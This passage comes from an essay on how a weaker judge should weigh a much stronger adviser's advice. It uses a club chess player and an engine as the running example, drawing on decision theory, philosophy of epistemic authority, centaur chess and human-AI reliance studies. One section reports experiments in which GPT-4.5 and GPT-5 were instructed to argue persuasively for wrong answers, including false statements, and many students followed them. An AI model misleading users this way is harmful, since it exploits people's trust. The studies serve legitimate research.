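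Correlation causes a different problem when the user doesn't know how good the adviser is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a person who estimates some quantity, such as the result of an experiment, and may adjust the estimate after seeing the AI's. The person wants an adjustment that is sure to reduce the average squared error, whatever the AI's true quality turns out to be within a plausible range. Let δ be the lowest covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth that the person considers possible, where covariance measures how strongly two quantities vary together. Let γ be the highest possible covariance between the AI's errors and the person's, and h the share of the variance in the person's own estimates that comes from error. An adjustment that is sure to help exists exactly when

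γ < δh

and the largest gain that the person can count on is (δh − γ)² divided by the variance of the AI's estimates. If δ = 0.4, h = 0.5 and that variance is 1, the gain is 0.04 when the errors are uncorrelated, 0.01 when γ is 0.1, and nothing when γ reaches 0.2.

This result doesn't contradict the odds formula, which takes p as known. If the person knew the AI's quality exactly, any information in its estimate that the person didn't already have would be useful. In forecasting and social science data, Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated, which is the harder case. Asking the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it.

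### How a novice can judge an expert

To use the rule, the club player needs figures for p_in and p_out, but she can't mark the engine's moves herself. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, discusses the general form of this problem, in which a novice has to decide which of two experts to believe. The novice may have five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that the experts give
- the agreement of other experts
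- appraisals by third parties, including formal credentials
- signs of interest or bias
- the experts' track records

Goldman suggests that track records may be the best of these. A novice can use them because anyone may later be able to judge a statement that only experts can judge today. Only an astronomer can now assess the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it was right. Similarly, the club player can't tell whether a pawn push is the best move, but she can see who wins the game. The results give her excellent evidence about the engine's play over whole games, but weaker evidence about single moves.

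An engine's arguments are its lines of play. The club player can see that a line wins a piece, but not that the quiet position at the end of another line is good. Goldman points out that a novice can also learn from how an argument goes. If one expert has an answer to every objection and the other doesn't, the first probably knows more. The club player can test the engine this way by playing out each of her objections to the pawn push. But if the engine refutes them all, that is partly because it is so much stronger than she is. It would probably beat her from a slightly worse position too.

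Agreement among experts counts only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose Stockfish recommends a move and Leela agrees. The odds that the move is right should then be multiplied by

P(Leela agrees, given that Stockfish is right) / P(Leela agrees, given that Stockfish is wrong)

If Leela agrees with 90% of Stockfish's right moves and 45% of its wrong ones, its agreement doubles the odds that a move is right. If it agrees with 90% of both, its agreement doesn't change the odds, however good Leela is. Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers, who add no weight to the guru's opinion even if all of them are as reliable as the guru. The club player would have to know something about how the developers trained the two engines to estimate the ratio between these rates, so using this kind of evidence takes some expertise.

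Bias matters little with a chess engine but a lot elsewhere. In a study Goldman cites, 38% of published reports on new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions when the sponsor was a nonprofit, compared with 5% when it was a drug company.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the club player has checked 300 of the engine's recommendations and found no failures. If the true failure rate is e, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − e)^n. This falls to 5% when e is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With n = 300, it gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

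That bound is usually the wrong number to put into a decision rule. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows why with a case from Smith's family. A screening programme had tested about 13,000 newborns for certain genetic disorders without a false positive when Smith's daughter became the first to test positive. The rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 0.023%. Using this bound as the estimate gives her a less than 2% chance of having the disorder. But the average estimate of the rate, which also drew on expert opinion about the test, was 1 in 14,000, which gives a 5.3% chance. Using the bound therefore made the disorder look less likely, even though the bound seems cautious.

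The average is also the right figure for the engine's failure rate. If the club player starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, her average estimate after 300 cases without a failure is 1/302, or 0.33%. For a case that is certainly in the domain, this gives odds of about 200 to 1 in the engine's favour, compared with 66 to 1 using the 1% bound. If wrongly following the advice were 100 times as bad as wrongly refusing it, she would follow it using the average but refuse it using the bound. Winkler and colleagues warn that such estimates depend heavily on the user's starting assumptions, even among those that statisticians regard as neutral, and recommend using whatever knowledge is available.

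The rule of three also applies within subgroups. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug safety to set an upper limit on the rate of a side effect in one sex or age group when nobody in that group has had it. If only three of the club player's 300 positions were blocked, she has just three cases of that type, with no failures. The approximation is too rough for so few cases, but the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 63% on the failure rate.

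If none of the 300 lay outside the domain, the chance of such a record is p_in^300, which doesn't contain p_out, so the record gives her no direct reason to change what she believed about p_out. To conclude that an adviser so good inside its domain is probably good outside it too, she has to assume a link between the two, which the record can't test. FourCastNet's good forecasts of ordinary weather, for example, did not show whether it could forecast a Category 5 storm.

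The threshold for following the advice is sensitive to p_out. With the other figures unchanged and equal stakes, she needs d above 0.61 if p_out is 0, but only above 0.21 if it is 0.50. Because p rises in proportion to p_out, she can use the expected value of p_out instead of assuming the worst, though she may have little to base it on.

### When experience produces expertise

If no track record exists for the cases in question, the user can ask whether the adviser could have learned to handle them. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman, who had studied the errors of intuition, and Klein, who had studied its successes, agreed on two conditions for human professionals to learn this kind of skill. The environment must contain reliable cues to what will happen, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with rapid and clear feedback. Fire commanders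 and nurses who care for newborns generally meet both conditions. People who pick individual stocks or forecast distant political events don't, because their environments offer hardly any reliable cues.

Kahneman and Klein think confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions, because a wrong intuition can feel just like a right one. They also find that most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Auditors may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud much less well, and weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail. Both the professionals and those who watch them have trouble seeing where the skill ends.

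Chess easily meets the first condition. An engine that learns from self-play also gets quick and definite feedback from an enormous number of games, but only on the positions that come up in them. That feedback can even mislead it if both sides misjudge the same positions, which may be how KataGo developed its weakness. Kahneman and Klein describe a human equivalent, an early 20th-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid and checked by feeling the patient's tongue. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true.

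Kahneman and Klein set further requirements for algorithms. An algorithm's designers need the right variables, a measurable criterion of success, a body of similar cases and enough benefit to justify the cost. Conditions must also be unlikely to change in a way that makes the algorithm obsolete. A user who doubts that there were similar cases, or that conditions have stayed the same, should lower d.

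The same two conditions help the club player to estimate q. She has had years of practice, but the result of a game is poor feedback on a single move. She would learn more by writing down her choice in each of 50 positions before seeing the engine's, then checking both with a much longer search. Comparing her choices with the engine's quickly shows how often they disagree, but finding out who was right takes longer.

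### Measuring reliance

Most studies judge whether people rely on advice sensibly by whether the advice turned out to be correct. A widely used definition, quoted in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), requires the user to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes one such measure, the share of cases in which people who were wrong at first switch to correct advice. By this kind of standard, someone who follows advice that had a 95% chance of being right has relied on it too much if it turns out to be wrong.

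Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, judge people by what they could have known at the time. They define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. They then compare the person's average score with three others:

- the baseline, which is the better of always following the AI and never following it
- the benchmark, which is the score of an ideal decision-maker who has all the available information and chooses between the two answers case by case
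- the score of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the person does

The gap between the benchmark and the third score is the reliance loss, which comes from following the advice too often or too rarely. The gap between the third score and the person's own score is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the advice in the wrong cases.

Suppose the club player can see whether a position lies in the domain, as half of them do. Always following the engine gives an accuracy of 0.69, the baseline. The ideal is to follow the engine inside the domain and her own judgment outside it, which gives 0.79 and means following the engine in 44% of disagreements. If she follows it in a random 44% of disagreements instead, her reliance loss is zero, but her accuracy is only 0.64. She would do better to follow the engine every time, even though that is far more often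 than the ideal.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suspected that explanations led people to follow the AI too often. People did follow it somewhat too often, but this lowered their scores very little. Nearly all of their shortfall from the ideal score came from following it on the wrong questions. The size of that shortfall is uncertain because the ideal score was estimated from the same data and may be too high, though a coarser estimate led to the same conclusions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their opinions.

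*Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula that shows how hard it is to improve on a much stronger adviser. Let H be the rate at which the user accepts right advice when her own answer is wrong, and F the rate at which she accepts wrong advice when her own answer is right. If errors are independent, her final accuracy is

pq + q(1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − q)H

Inside the domain, where p = 0.98 and q = 0.60, a user who accepts 95% of the right advice and half of the wrong advice has an accuracy of 0.966, lower than the 0.98 she would reach by accepting everything. She is ten times as likely to reject the engine's advice when it is wrong as when it is right, but to exceed 0.98 she would have to be at least 33 times as likely.

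## Whether the weaker party's own judgement still adds anything

If the club player can't tell the engine's right advice from its wrong advice nearly that well, perhaps she should give no weight to her own reasons for exchanging rooks. Some philosophers think that a much better judge's verdict should replace a person's own reasons, while others think she should weigh the verdict together with them.

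### Replacing one's own reasons

The first position is the pre-emption view. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed it for practical authorities such as governments, and Linda Zagzebski later applied it to belief. On this view, the club player may remember why she liked the exchange, but she should no longer use those reasons to judge which move is better.

Raz argues from track records. Suppose a chess player forms her own view and gives the engine's answer extra weight because it is usually right, but keeps her own answer when she feels strongly enough. Whenever she overrules the engine, she relies on the less reliable judge. If the engine is right 98% of the time and she is right 60% of the time, with independent errors, she is right in only 3% of their disagreements. If she overrules it in a random tenth of those disagreements, her accuracy falls from 98% to about 94%.

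Constantin and Grundmann give a second argument in *Epistemic Authority*. They treat an authority's belief as an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to stop relying on some evidence rather than evidence that the conclusion is false. If a wall looks red and you learn that a red lamp is shining on it, its appearance is no longer good evidence that it is red, though you have no new evidence that it is white. Similarly, the club player learns that a better judge has already evaluated everything she noticed on the board. If she then adds the open file as a reason for the exchange, she counts it twice, like the physician who multiplied the AI's odds by those of a test the AI had already used.

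### Weighing everything together

Defenders of the total-evidence view, such as Jennifer Lackey, treat expert testimony as one piece of evidence among others, though often a very strong one. Their best-known example is a doctor who has always given good advice and now tells a patient to take 4,000 pills every hour. If the doctor's verdict replaces all the patient's own reasons, the patient seems to have no way to recognise that the advice is absurd.

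The authority may also lack some of the evidence. An amateur detective who finds a clue that the police have missed shouldn't just adopt the chief inspector's opinion. Christoph Jäger adds, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), that pre-emption gives odd results when a person and an authority already agree, perhaps for the same reasons, because the person would then have to set good reasons aside. Dormandy objects in *Epistemic Authority* (2017) that someone who has reasons for a belief but doesn't use them is no longer justified in holding it. These last two objections matter to a player who wants to understand chess, but less to one who only wants to pick the better move, since replacing her own reasons might still make her more accurate.

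Zagzebski replies to the pill example that the patient can be surer that 4,000 pills are too many than that the doctor is a reliable guide. The patient should therefore stop treating the doctor as an authority on this point. *Preemptive Authority* argues that the pre-emption view still allows laypeople to reject some outrageous expert judgements, but warns against rejecting a verdict merely because it seems outrageous, since some such verdicts are true. Chess provides many examples, because a queen sacrifice that looks absurd to a club player may win by force. The detective should hand over the clue and then accept the inspector's revised opinion. Without an inspector to ask, the detective has to guess how the clue fits with everything else the police know, and may guess badly.

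A defender of total evidence can reply that the patient still used medical knowledge to judge the doctor. Supporters of pre-emption can accept this, because they let people use their own reasons to judge whether an adviser is an authority on a question, but not to settle the question once the authority has answered it. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes the resulting tension between using evidence to identify authorities and believing them on their authority. Some defenders of pre-emption also limit its scope. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, allows a person to disagree with an authority in a limited range of cases, and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority and Thinking for Oneself*, grants that it would be a catastrophe if laypeople stopped thinking for themselves altogether.

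When only accuracy matters, the pre-emption view seems right if the user is certain that the adviser is better informed and a better judge of the question. But the club player is rarely certain of this. If she is only half sure that a position lies in the engine's domain, her own view of the position should still affect what she believes, as the total-evidence view implies.

### Machines as authorities

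Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this dispute to AI systems. Following Rico Hauswald, Lange thinks some of them may qualify as epistemic authorities, because authority depends on reliability rather than on having beliefs. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions. A club player who only wants to know which move is better can leave that question open, since the track-record argument depends only on accuracy.

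Lange finds pre-emption riskier with machines than with people. Users may assume that a system with an excellent record has already taken their own reasons into account. An AI system also doesn't hesitate or show self-doubt as a human expert might. If it gives no reasons, a user who drops her own has nothing to replace them with. The first worry hardly applies to the position on the chessboard, because the engine takes in all of it. It does apply to facts off the board, such as a player's opponent having only two minutes left on the clock.

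Lange therefore proposes that a user should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider deference if

- the question lies outside the system's validated domain
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees
- the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange calls this a total-evidence view. But when none of the four conditions holds, the user defers, so in practice the rule is close to pre-emption with a list of exceptions. He thinks few current systems easily meet the standard for deference, but that narrow, clinically validated tools for reading medical images come close.

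### Errors that the user cannot predict

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, calls an agent "efficient" if an observer cannot improve on its judgement. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient relative to you, within a domain, if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict. An agent is epistemically efficient if you can't predict the direction in which its estimates are wrong, and instrumentally efficient if you can't think of a strategy that would serve its goals better than the one it chooses.

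An efficient agent can still be wrong. Even a superintelligent system might not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star. But if a person could work out that its estimate would be 10% too high, the system could presumably use the same reasoning to correct it. Similarly, share prices are often wrong in hindsight, yet hardly anyone can reliably predict changes of 10% in a month for large, heavily traded companies.

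If e is the agent's estimate of a quantity X, and I is anything the observer knows, epistemic efficiency amounts to

E(X − e | I) = 0

where E is the average according to the observer's own probabilities.

According to Arbital, an ordinary person should treat a modern chess program as instrumentally efficient relative to them. If the program makes a surprising move, they should conclude that the move is better than it looks, or that the one they expected is worse. This does not apply to everyone, because a grandmaster with hours to think might find a real improvement on the program's move.

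Efficiency can also fail for one type of position and hold for the rest. If the club player recognises a fortress that the engine rates at +3.00, she can predict the direction of the engine's error, even if she can't do so in any other position. The definition of efficiency also measures strategies by the agent's own goals, and an engine's goals don't include finding moves that she can follow up.

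She can test roughly whether the engine is efficient relative to her. In each of 50 positions, she writes down whether she thinks the engine's evaluation is too high or too low, then lets the engine search for much longer. If the evaluations don't move, on average, in the directions she predicted, she has found no sign that she can correct the engine. This test would miss many fortresses, because the engine may still evaluate a drawn position at +3.00 after a longer search.

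### What it means to defer

Philosophers who work with probabilities describe a trusted adviser as an expert function, a set of probabilities that a person treats as a better guide than her own. The simplest rule for using one is called Reflection. For a single statement q, it requires

P(q | the expert's probability for q is t) = t

so that someone who learns that the expert gives a 70% chance of rain also believes there is a 70% chance. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, show that this rule is too strict. It becomes inconsistent if the expert might be modest, meaning unsure whether its own opinions are the ones to defer to.

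Under the most popular repair, people adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that it is the expert. Dorst and colleagues object that this permits deference to an adviser who is always wrong. Suppose there are two possibilities, and the adviser always assigns 80% probability to the false one. If the adviser learned which opinions were the expert's, it could work out which possibility was true, so its corrected opinions would be perfect. Deferring to this adviser therefore satisfies the repaired rule, although anyone who bet on its actual opinions would lose every time.

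Their own proposal is that to defer to an expert is to prefer, for any decision, to let the expert's opinions settle it instead of one's own. They prove that this is equivalent to a rule about estimates that they call Total Trust,

E(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t, for every quantity X.

If the expert's estimate is high, yours should be high too, but the two needn't match. Deferring in this way is provably equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as your own on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

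People usually defer to an expert only on some questions. They defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain, for example, but not about whether to throw out old bananas. Dorst and colleagues show that when deference is limited in this way, someone can trust an expert enough to hand over decisions on a question and still improve on the expert's probabilities. One of their examples, applied to chess, has four equally likely cases. The engine might put the chance that an attack works at 100% in the first case, 60% in the second and third, and 0% in the fourth. The attack works only in the first two cases, so when the engine gives 60%, the true chance is 50%.

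Now suppose that a successful attack gains the club player 1 point and a failed one costs her 1.2.

| How she decides | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Without hearing the engine | 0 |
| Letting the engine's probabilities decide | 0.20 |
| Hearing the engine, then reading 60% as 50% | 0.25 |

If she has heard nothing, she should not attack. The engine's 60% favours attacking, because 0.6 × 1 is more than 0.4 × 1.2, but her corrected 50% does not. She does better to hand the decision to the engine than to ignore it, and better still to correct its probability first. She contributes knowledge of how well the engine's probabilities match results, which doesn't require her to see anything on the board that it missed.

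These ideas are all relative to a domain. An authority is an authority on some subject, an agent is efficient within a domain, and a person defers on a question. The user can't learn from any of them whether her case belongs to the relevant domain.

### Chess players with engines

Chess offers a practical test of whether the weaker partner still adds anything. In 1998 Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each could consult a computer, a format Kasparov called advanced chess. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid chess without computers a month earlier. The computers seem to have removed much of Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

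Freestyle chess tournaments were open to people, programs, and centaurs, which are teams of people and programs in which a human has the final say. Two American amateurs with three computers won the first event in 2005, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that centaurs consistently took first place in the eight tournaments between 2005 and 2008, even though programs were already superhuman. It also cites a study by Krakowski, Luger and Raisch that compared players' results with and without computers and found that strong human players were not necessarily strong centaurs.

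These results suggest that people contributed something, but not that they saw better moves than the programs. A centaur could also gain from faster hardware, better opening preparation, or comparing several programs and giving the critical lines more time. The programs were also much weaker than today's, so they left more for a human to correct.

The closest present equivalent is correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use engines. Nearly all games between leading players now end in draws. This is consistent with the humans adding little, but doesn't prove it. If the engines on both sides already hold the draw, a human who chose the lines well would get the same result as one who copied the first recommendation.

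### An experiment with simulated centaurs

Shoresh and Loewenstein built a team from two programs to study the choice of moves on its own. They paired the human-like Maia, in a version rated 1900, with Leela, which learned only by playing against itself. Neither program used search. If the two agreed on a move, the team played it. Otherwise, a selector chose between their two moves.

The first team, Maia and a Leela network of about the same strength, played 1,000 games from 500 openings against a weakened Stockfish. The table gives the average score for each way of choosing.

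| Who chooses the move | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.352 |
| Maia alone | 0.400 |
| Stockfish 14, looking one half-move ahead | 0.478 |
| Stockfish 14, best result with deeper search | 0.501 |
| Selector trained on this team's results | 0.544 |
| Oracle that simulates the rest of the game | 0.799 |

A random choice between the two moves gave a score between those of Maia and Leela, so the gains came from choosing well between them. Making the selector better at chess soon stopped helping. At a search depth of 15, Stockfish 14 would have scored 0.942 playing its own moves, yet as a selector it never raised the team above 0.501. Shoresh and Loewenstein think Stockfish evaluated each move as though it would play the rest of the game itself, as an engine does when it advises a club player.

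The trained selector was never taught chess and didn't see the two proposed moves. It learned which partner to rely on from the position alone, by playing out both moves many times and comparing the results. It still learned some chess, since it attended more to pieces than to empty squares, and more to pieces under attack than to others. But it didn't attend especially to the squares involved in the proposed moves, which suggests that it assessed the players rather than the moves.

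No simple rule describes what it learned. In the 1980s, researchers found that computers were better at tactics and people were better at judging positions, particularly pawn structures. Shoresh and Loewenstein tested 15 such features, including the number of pawn islands and the freedom of the king, and each differed only slightly between the positions given to Maia and those given to Leela. Combining the features linearly did not help, but a neural network that combined them in more complex ways raised the team's score to 0.47.

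These gains disappeared as Leela became stronger than Maia. Shoresh and Loewenstein tried three stronger Leela networks, each against an opponent of about its own strength. With the first, the trained selector and Stockfish each still made the team better than Leela alone, and Stockfish was now the better selector. With the other two, neither selector improved on Leela. The oracle still did, though it rarely chose Maia's move. The weaker partner therefore seems to help in a few important decisions, which are hard to find.

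The oracle knew how the opponent would reply, so it could try both moves and keep whichever led to the better result. This might raise its score even if neither player understood anything the other didn't, so the score isn't a reliable measure of human insight. Shoresh and Loewenstein report no comparable team of two machine-trained players, so it isn't clear how much of the gain depends on Maia's resemblance to humans. No people took part in the experiments. But if trained selectors already fail when Leela plays without search, a club player has little chance of picking out the few moves on which Leela is right and a full-strength engine is wrong.

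### Human–AI teams in other fields

Experiments with people show a similar pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two partners. It tended to beat both partners when people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating content.

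These averages describe how well people used AI in the experiments, and dividing the work better might have produced gains. But the club player is making a decision with a much stronger partner, and in that kind of situation the combination usually did worse.

### Better moves and knowledge of the domain

The evidence on choosing moves doesn't show whether she can recognise that a question lies outside the engine's domain. Recognising this may help even if she never finds a better move inside the domain, but only if she raises few false alarms. Using the earlier accuracies (the engine is right 98% of the time inside its domain and 40% outside it, and she is right 60% of the time), her chance of being right rises by 20 percentage points when she correctly switches to her own judgement and falls by 38 when she switches wrongly. If 1% of cases lie outside the domain and she recognises 80% of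 them, her overall accuracy improves only if she wrongly suspects fewer than about 0.4% of the other cases. If half of all cases lie outside, that limit rises to about 42%.

The weaker player can easily recognise some situations outside the engine's domain, without false alarms. She knows whether she and her friend have agreed to count stalemate as a win, whether she needs only a draw, and whether she has ever managed to play the kind of position the engine recommends. The engine doesn't receive any of this information, and she doesn't have to be good at chess to know it.

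Unusual positions are harder for a club player to notice than changed rules, because she has to recognise them on the board, where the engine is generally the better judge. A fortress is an exception that a human can learn to spot, but only with some knowledge of chess. Lange worries that experts who always defer to AI will lose the skill they need to notice when a problem is beyond its abilities. A club player who stopped thinking about positions for herself would still know that the rules had changed, but she might no longer notice a fortress.

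## How people weigh expert and machine advice in experiments

Lange is concerned about people who defer too readily, but in the experiment closest to the club player's situation, players deferred too little. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, asked 102 tournament players in Lebanon to evaluate 20 positions from past games. For each position, the players chose whether White or Black was ahead and whether the lead was 0.7 or 2.4 pawns. After each set of ten, they saw another person's answers to the same positions and could revise their own.

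One adviser, an International Master rated 2335, had a higher rating than any of the players and had judged 75% of the positions correctly. The other was a casual player with no rating who had judged 15% correctly, which is worse than guessing. The researchers used engine evaluations as the correct answers, and each player won $10 if a randomly chosen one of their answers was right.

The master's answers raised the weaker half of the players from 32.9% correct to 42.5%, and the stronger half from 41.2% to 50.8%, a gain of 9.6 points for each group. If the players had followed the advice whenever it was more likely to be right than they were, the weaker ones would have gained another 30 points and the stronger ones another 22. The weaker players got only about a quarter of the possible benefit. Bouacida and colleagues had not planned this last comparison, because they did not expect players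 to take so little of the advice.

About half of the players knew how strong each adviser was. When they disagreed with the master, the weaker players kept their own answer 47% of the time and the stronger ones 53%. By the odds formula, if errors are independent, the master was about six times as likely as a weaker player to be the one who was right (0.75 × 0.67 to 0.33 × 0.25). These players did trust the casual player less, adopting his or her answer in only 10 to 14% of disagreements. The other players knew only that their adviser was equally likely to be either person, and the researchers found no sign that they could tell good advice from bad.

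It isn't clear why the players kept their answers. They knew the ratings, so they can hardly have thought they were better than the master. Bouacida and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control, or attachment to an answer they had already worked out. But players who reported a stronger desire for control on a questionnaire were no more likely to keep their answers.

The researchers chose a human adviser partly because chess players already regard engine analysis as the gold standard. A club player would probably follow Stockfish more readily than a stranger rated 2335, but this experiment can't show how much more.

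### Radiologists and fact-checkers

Professionals can also give too little weight to a machine's advice. In an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, study co-author Alex Moehring described how more than 225 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with the help of an AI trained on about 250,000 images. The AI alone was more accurate than about three quarters of the radiologists, so most would have improved by copying it. Yet on average, access to the AI did not change their accuracy.

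The radiologists moved their assessments towards the AI's, but not far enough. The average also combines two opposite effects. The AI's estimate made the radiologists more accurate when it was confident, particularly that a patient did not have the condition. When the AI was uncertain, they did worse than with no estimate. Moehring attributes this to the double counting that Amin and colleagues describe, since the radiologist and the AI have looked at the same image.

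Someone can give an AI too little weight and still be misled by it. In an invented example, 5% of patients have pneumonia, and a radiologist and an AI both estimate one patient's chance at 30% because of the same shadow. If neither has seen anything the other missed, the chance is still 30%. A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence multiplies the odds by about eight and gets 78%. Even a radiologist who gives it half the weight independent evidence deserves, multiplying the odds by the square root of eight, gets 55%. If both estimates had been 1%, the same mistake would lower the figure further without changing the decision to send the patient home.

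Moehring also described an experiment with fact-checkers, who saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than the AI would have done alone, and they sometimes overruled it when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. The main cause was overconfidence in their own information, whereas the radiologists judged their own information roughly correctly but underrated the AI.

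### Assistants that are always wrong

People can also follow bad advice far too often, especially when the adviser argues for it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave students 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. The students got about half right, then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered again.

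The adviser in the first three experiments was GPT-4.5, a language model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and let it make false statements. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. The table shows how often students adopted its answer to the fifth question.

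| Student's view of the fifth question | Feedback after each question | Adviser always right before | Right half of the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Students who received feedback relied much less on an adviser that had misled them. The adviser's record made no detectable difference among students who received none, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. The first two rows come from separate experiments, but the last two come from a single experiment that assigned feedback at random, so differences between the groups of students are unlikely to explain the result.

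In the second experiment, students who received no feedback rated the adviser that was always wrong as making more errors than the one that was always right (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale). They trusted the always-wrong adviser slightly less but followed it just as often. Students were also poor at explaining an adviser's errors. After the first experiment, they thought it about equally likely that the adviser had made honest mistakes and that someone had instructed it to mislead them.

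Jones and colleagues found that students relied heavily on the adviser from the first conversation, and that this reliance fell mainly when feedback exposed errors. The researchers had expected students to be wary at first and to trust the adviser more as it proved reliable.

A good record also led students to accept wrong advice. In the third experiment, the adviser argued for the wrong answer on the fifth question, which was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). Of the students who had seen the adviser proved right four times, 67% gave up their correct answer. Four successes are weak evidence, since they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%, by the calculation used for the club player's blocked positions.

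The researchers chose questions that are hard to answer by intuition and told the model to persuade, so these percentages are not estimates of how often ordinary assistants mislead people.

### Answers without arguments

In the third experiment, some students received only a line naming the supposedly correct answer, without reasons or a conversation. On the fifth question, 17% of them adopted the adviser's answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation.

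This made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but also less likely to follow correct advice. The first four questions included two that each student had confidently got wrong. Some students received hints that were always right, and learned after each question that the hint had been correct. When a hint contradicted their own answer, they followed it only about 30% of the time, and no more often on the fourth question than on the first. These students relied too little on their hints, while students in the same experiment whose hints were always wrong relied on them too much.

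An engine's recommendation, given without an explanation, is more like the hints than the conversations. Bouacida's players also saw answers without reasons, which may partly explain why they followed so few of the master's answers.

### Confidence, and human against machine advisers

In all four experiments, people who were less confident at the start were easier to persuade. Jones and colleagues combined the cases in which a language model disagreed with a participant and no one could tell from its record whether it was right this time. They used these cases to estimate how often participants would switch to the model's answer.

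| Participant's first answer | Switch at 50% confidence | Switch at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, so the model argues for the wrong answer | 82% | 60% |
| Wrong, so the model argues for the correct answer | 83% | 77% |

Arguing for the truth gave the model practically no advantage when people were 50% confident, but a 17-point advantage when they were 90% confident. Knowing something about a question seems to protect people against false arguments, but they usually ask for advice about things they don't know.

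The fourth experiment compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human advisers. The human advisers were other participants recruited online, and the researchers told them to argue for an assigned answer whether or not they believed it. Everyone received feedback, and the adviser was right on either all or half of the first four questions. Across all conversations, people ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's answer 65% of the time.

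Only the model was clearly more persuasive when it had a good record. On the fifth question, its advice persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right before and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

This doesn't show that people prefer a machine's advice to an expert's. The human advisers were not experts, and even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations. The instructions called both kinds of adviser "an advisor", though 94% of those who talked to the model realised it was an AI. The model's messages were about four times as long as a human adviser's, and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the human advisers. It may have persuaded people with better arguments, which may also have made its good record more convincing.

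### Sharing control with a chess program

In hand-and-brain chess, one partner (the brain) names a type of piece and the other (the hand) chooses a move for a piece of that type. In *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), eight members of a chess club chose one of these roles before every move, and a program took the other. In 381 choices, the players took the two roles almost equally often and switched 133 times.

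In interviews, most players said they let the program pick the piece when they had many options or didn't know what to do, much as Jones's participants gave up control when they were unsure. They preferred to pick it themselves when a valuable piece was in danger or they wanted to avoid a blunder. Moves after a switch were slightly worse, losing 43 centipawns on average instead of 33. But the players also switched more often in critical positions, where good moves may be harder to find.

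The players' trust in the program averaged 2.87 out of 6, just below the midpoint. It averaged 3.53 among the five who won their game and 1.77 among the three who drew. The players may have been judging the program by a result that also depended on their own moves. When the program did something unexpected, some took this as a sign of deeper insight, and others were frustrated that it had spoiled their plans.

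With only eight players, these patterns are suggestive at best. The program was also far from superhuman, since it was a version of Maia that plays like a person rated 1500. The players' own ratings ranged from 400 to 2200, and nobody told them how strong the program was. In *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess*, Yang, one of the researchers, expects that people with Stockfish as a partner would let it be the brain almost every time, but the study did not test this.

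### Telling players that a program is superhuman

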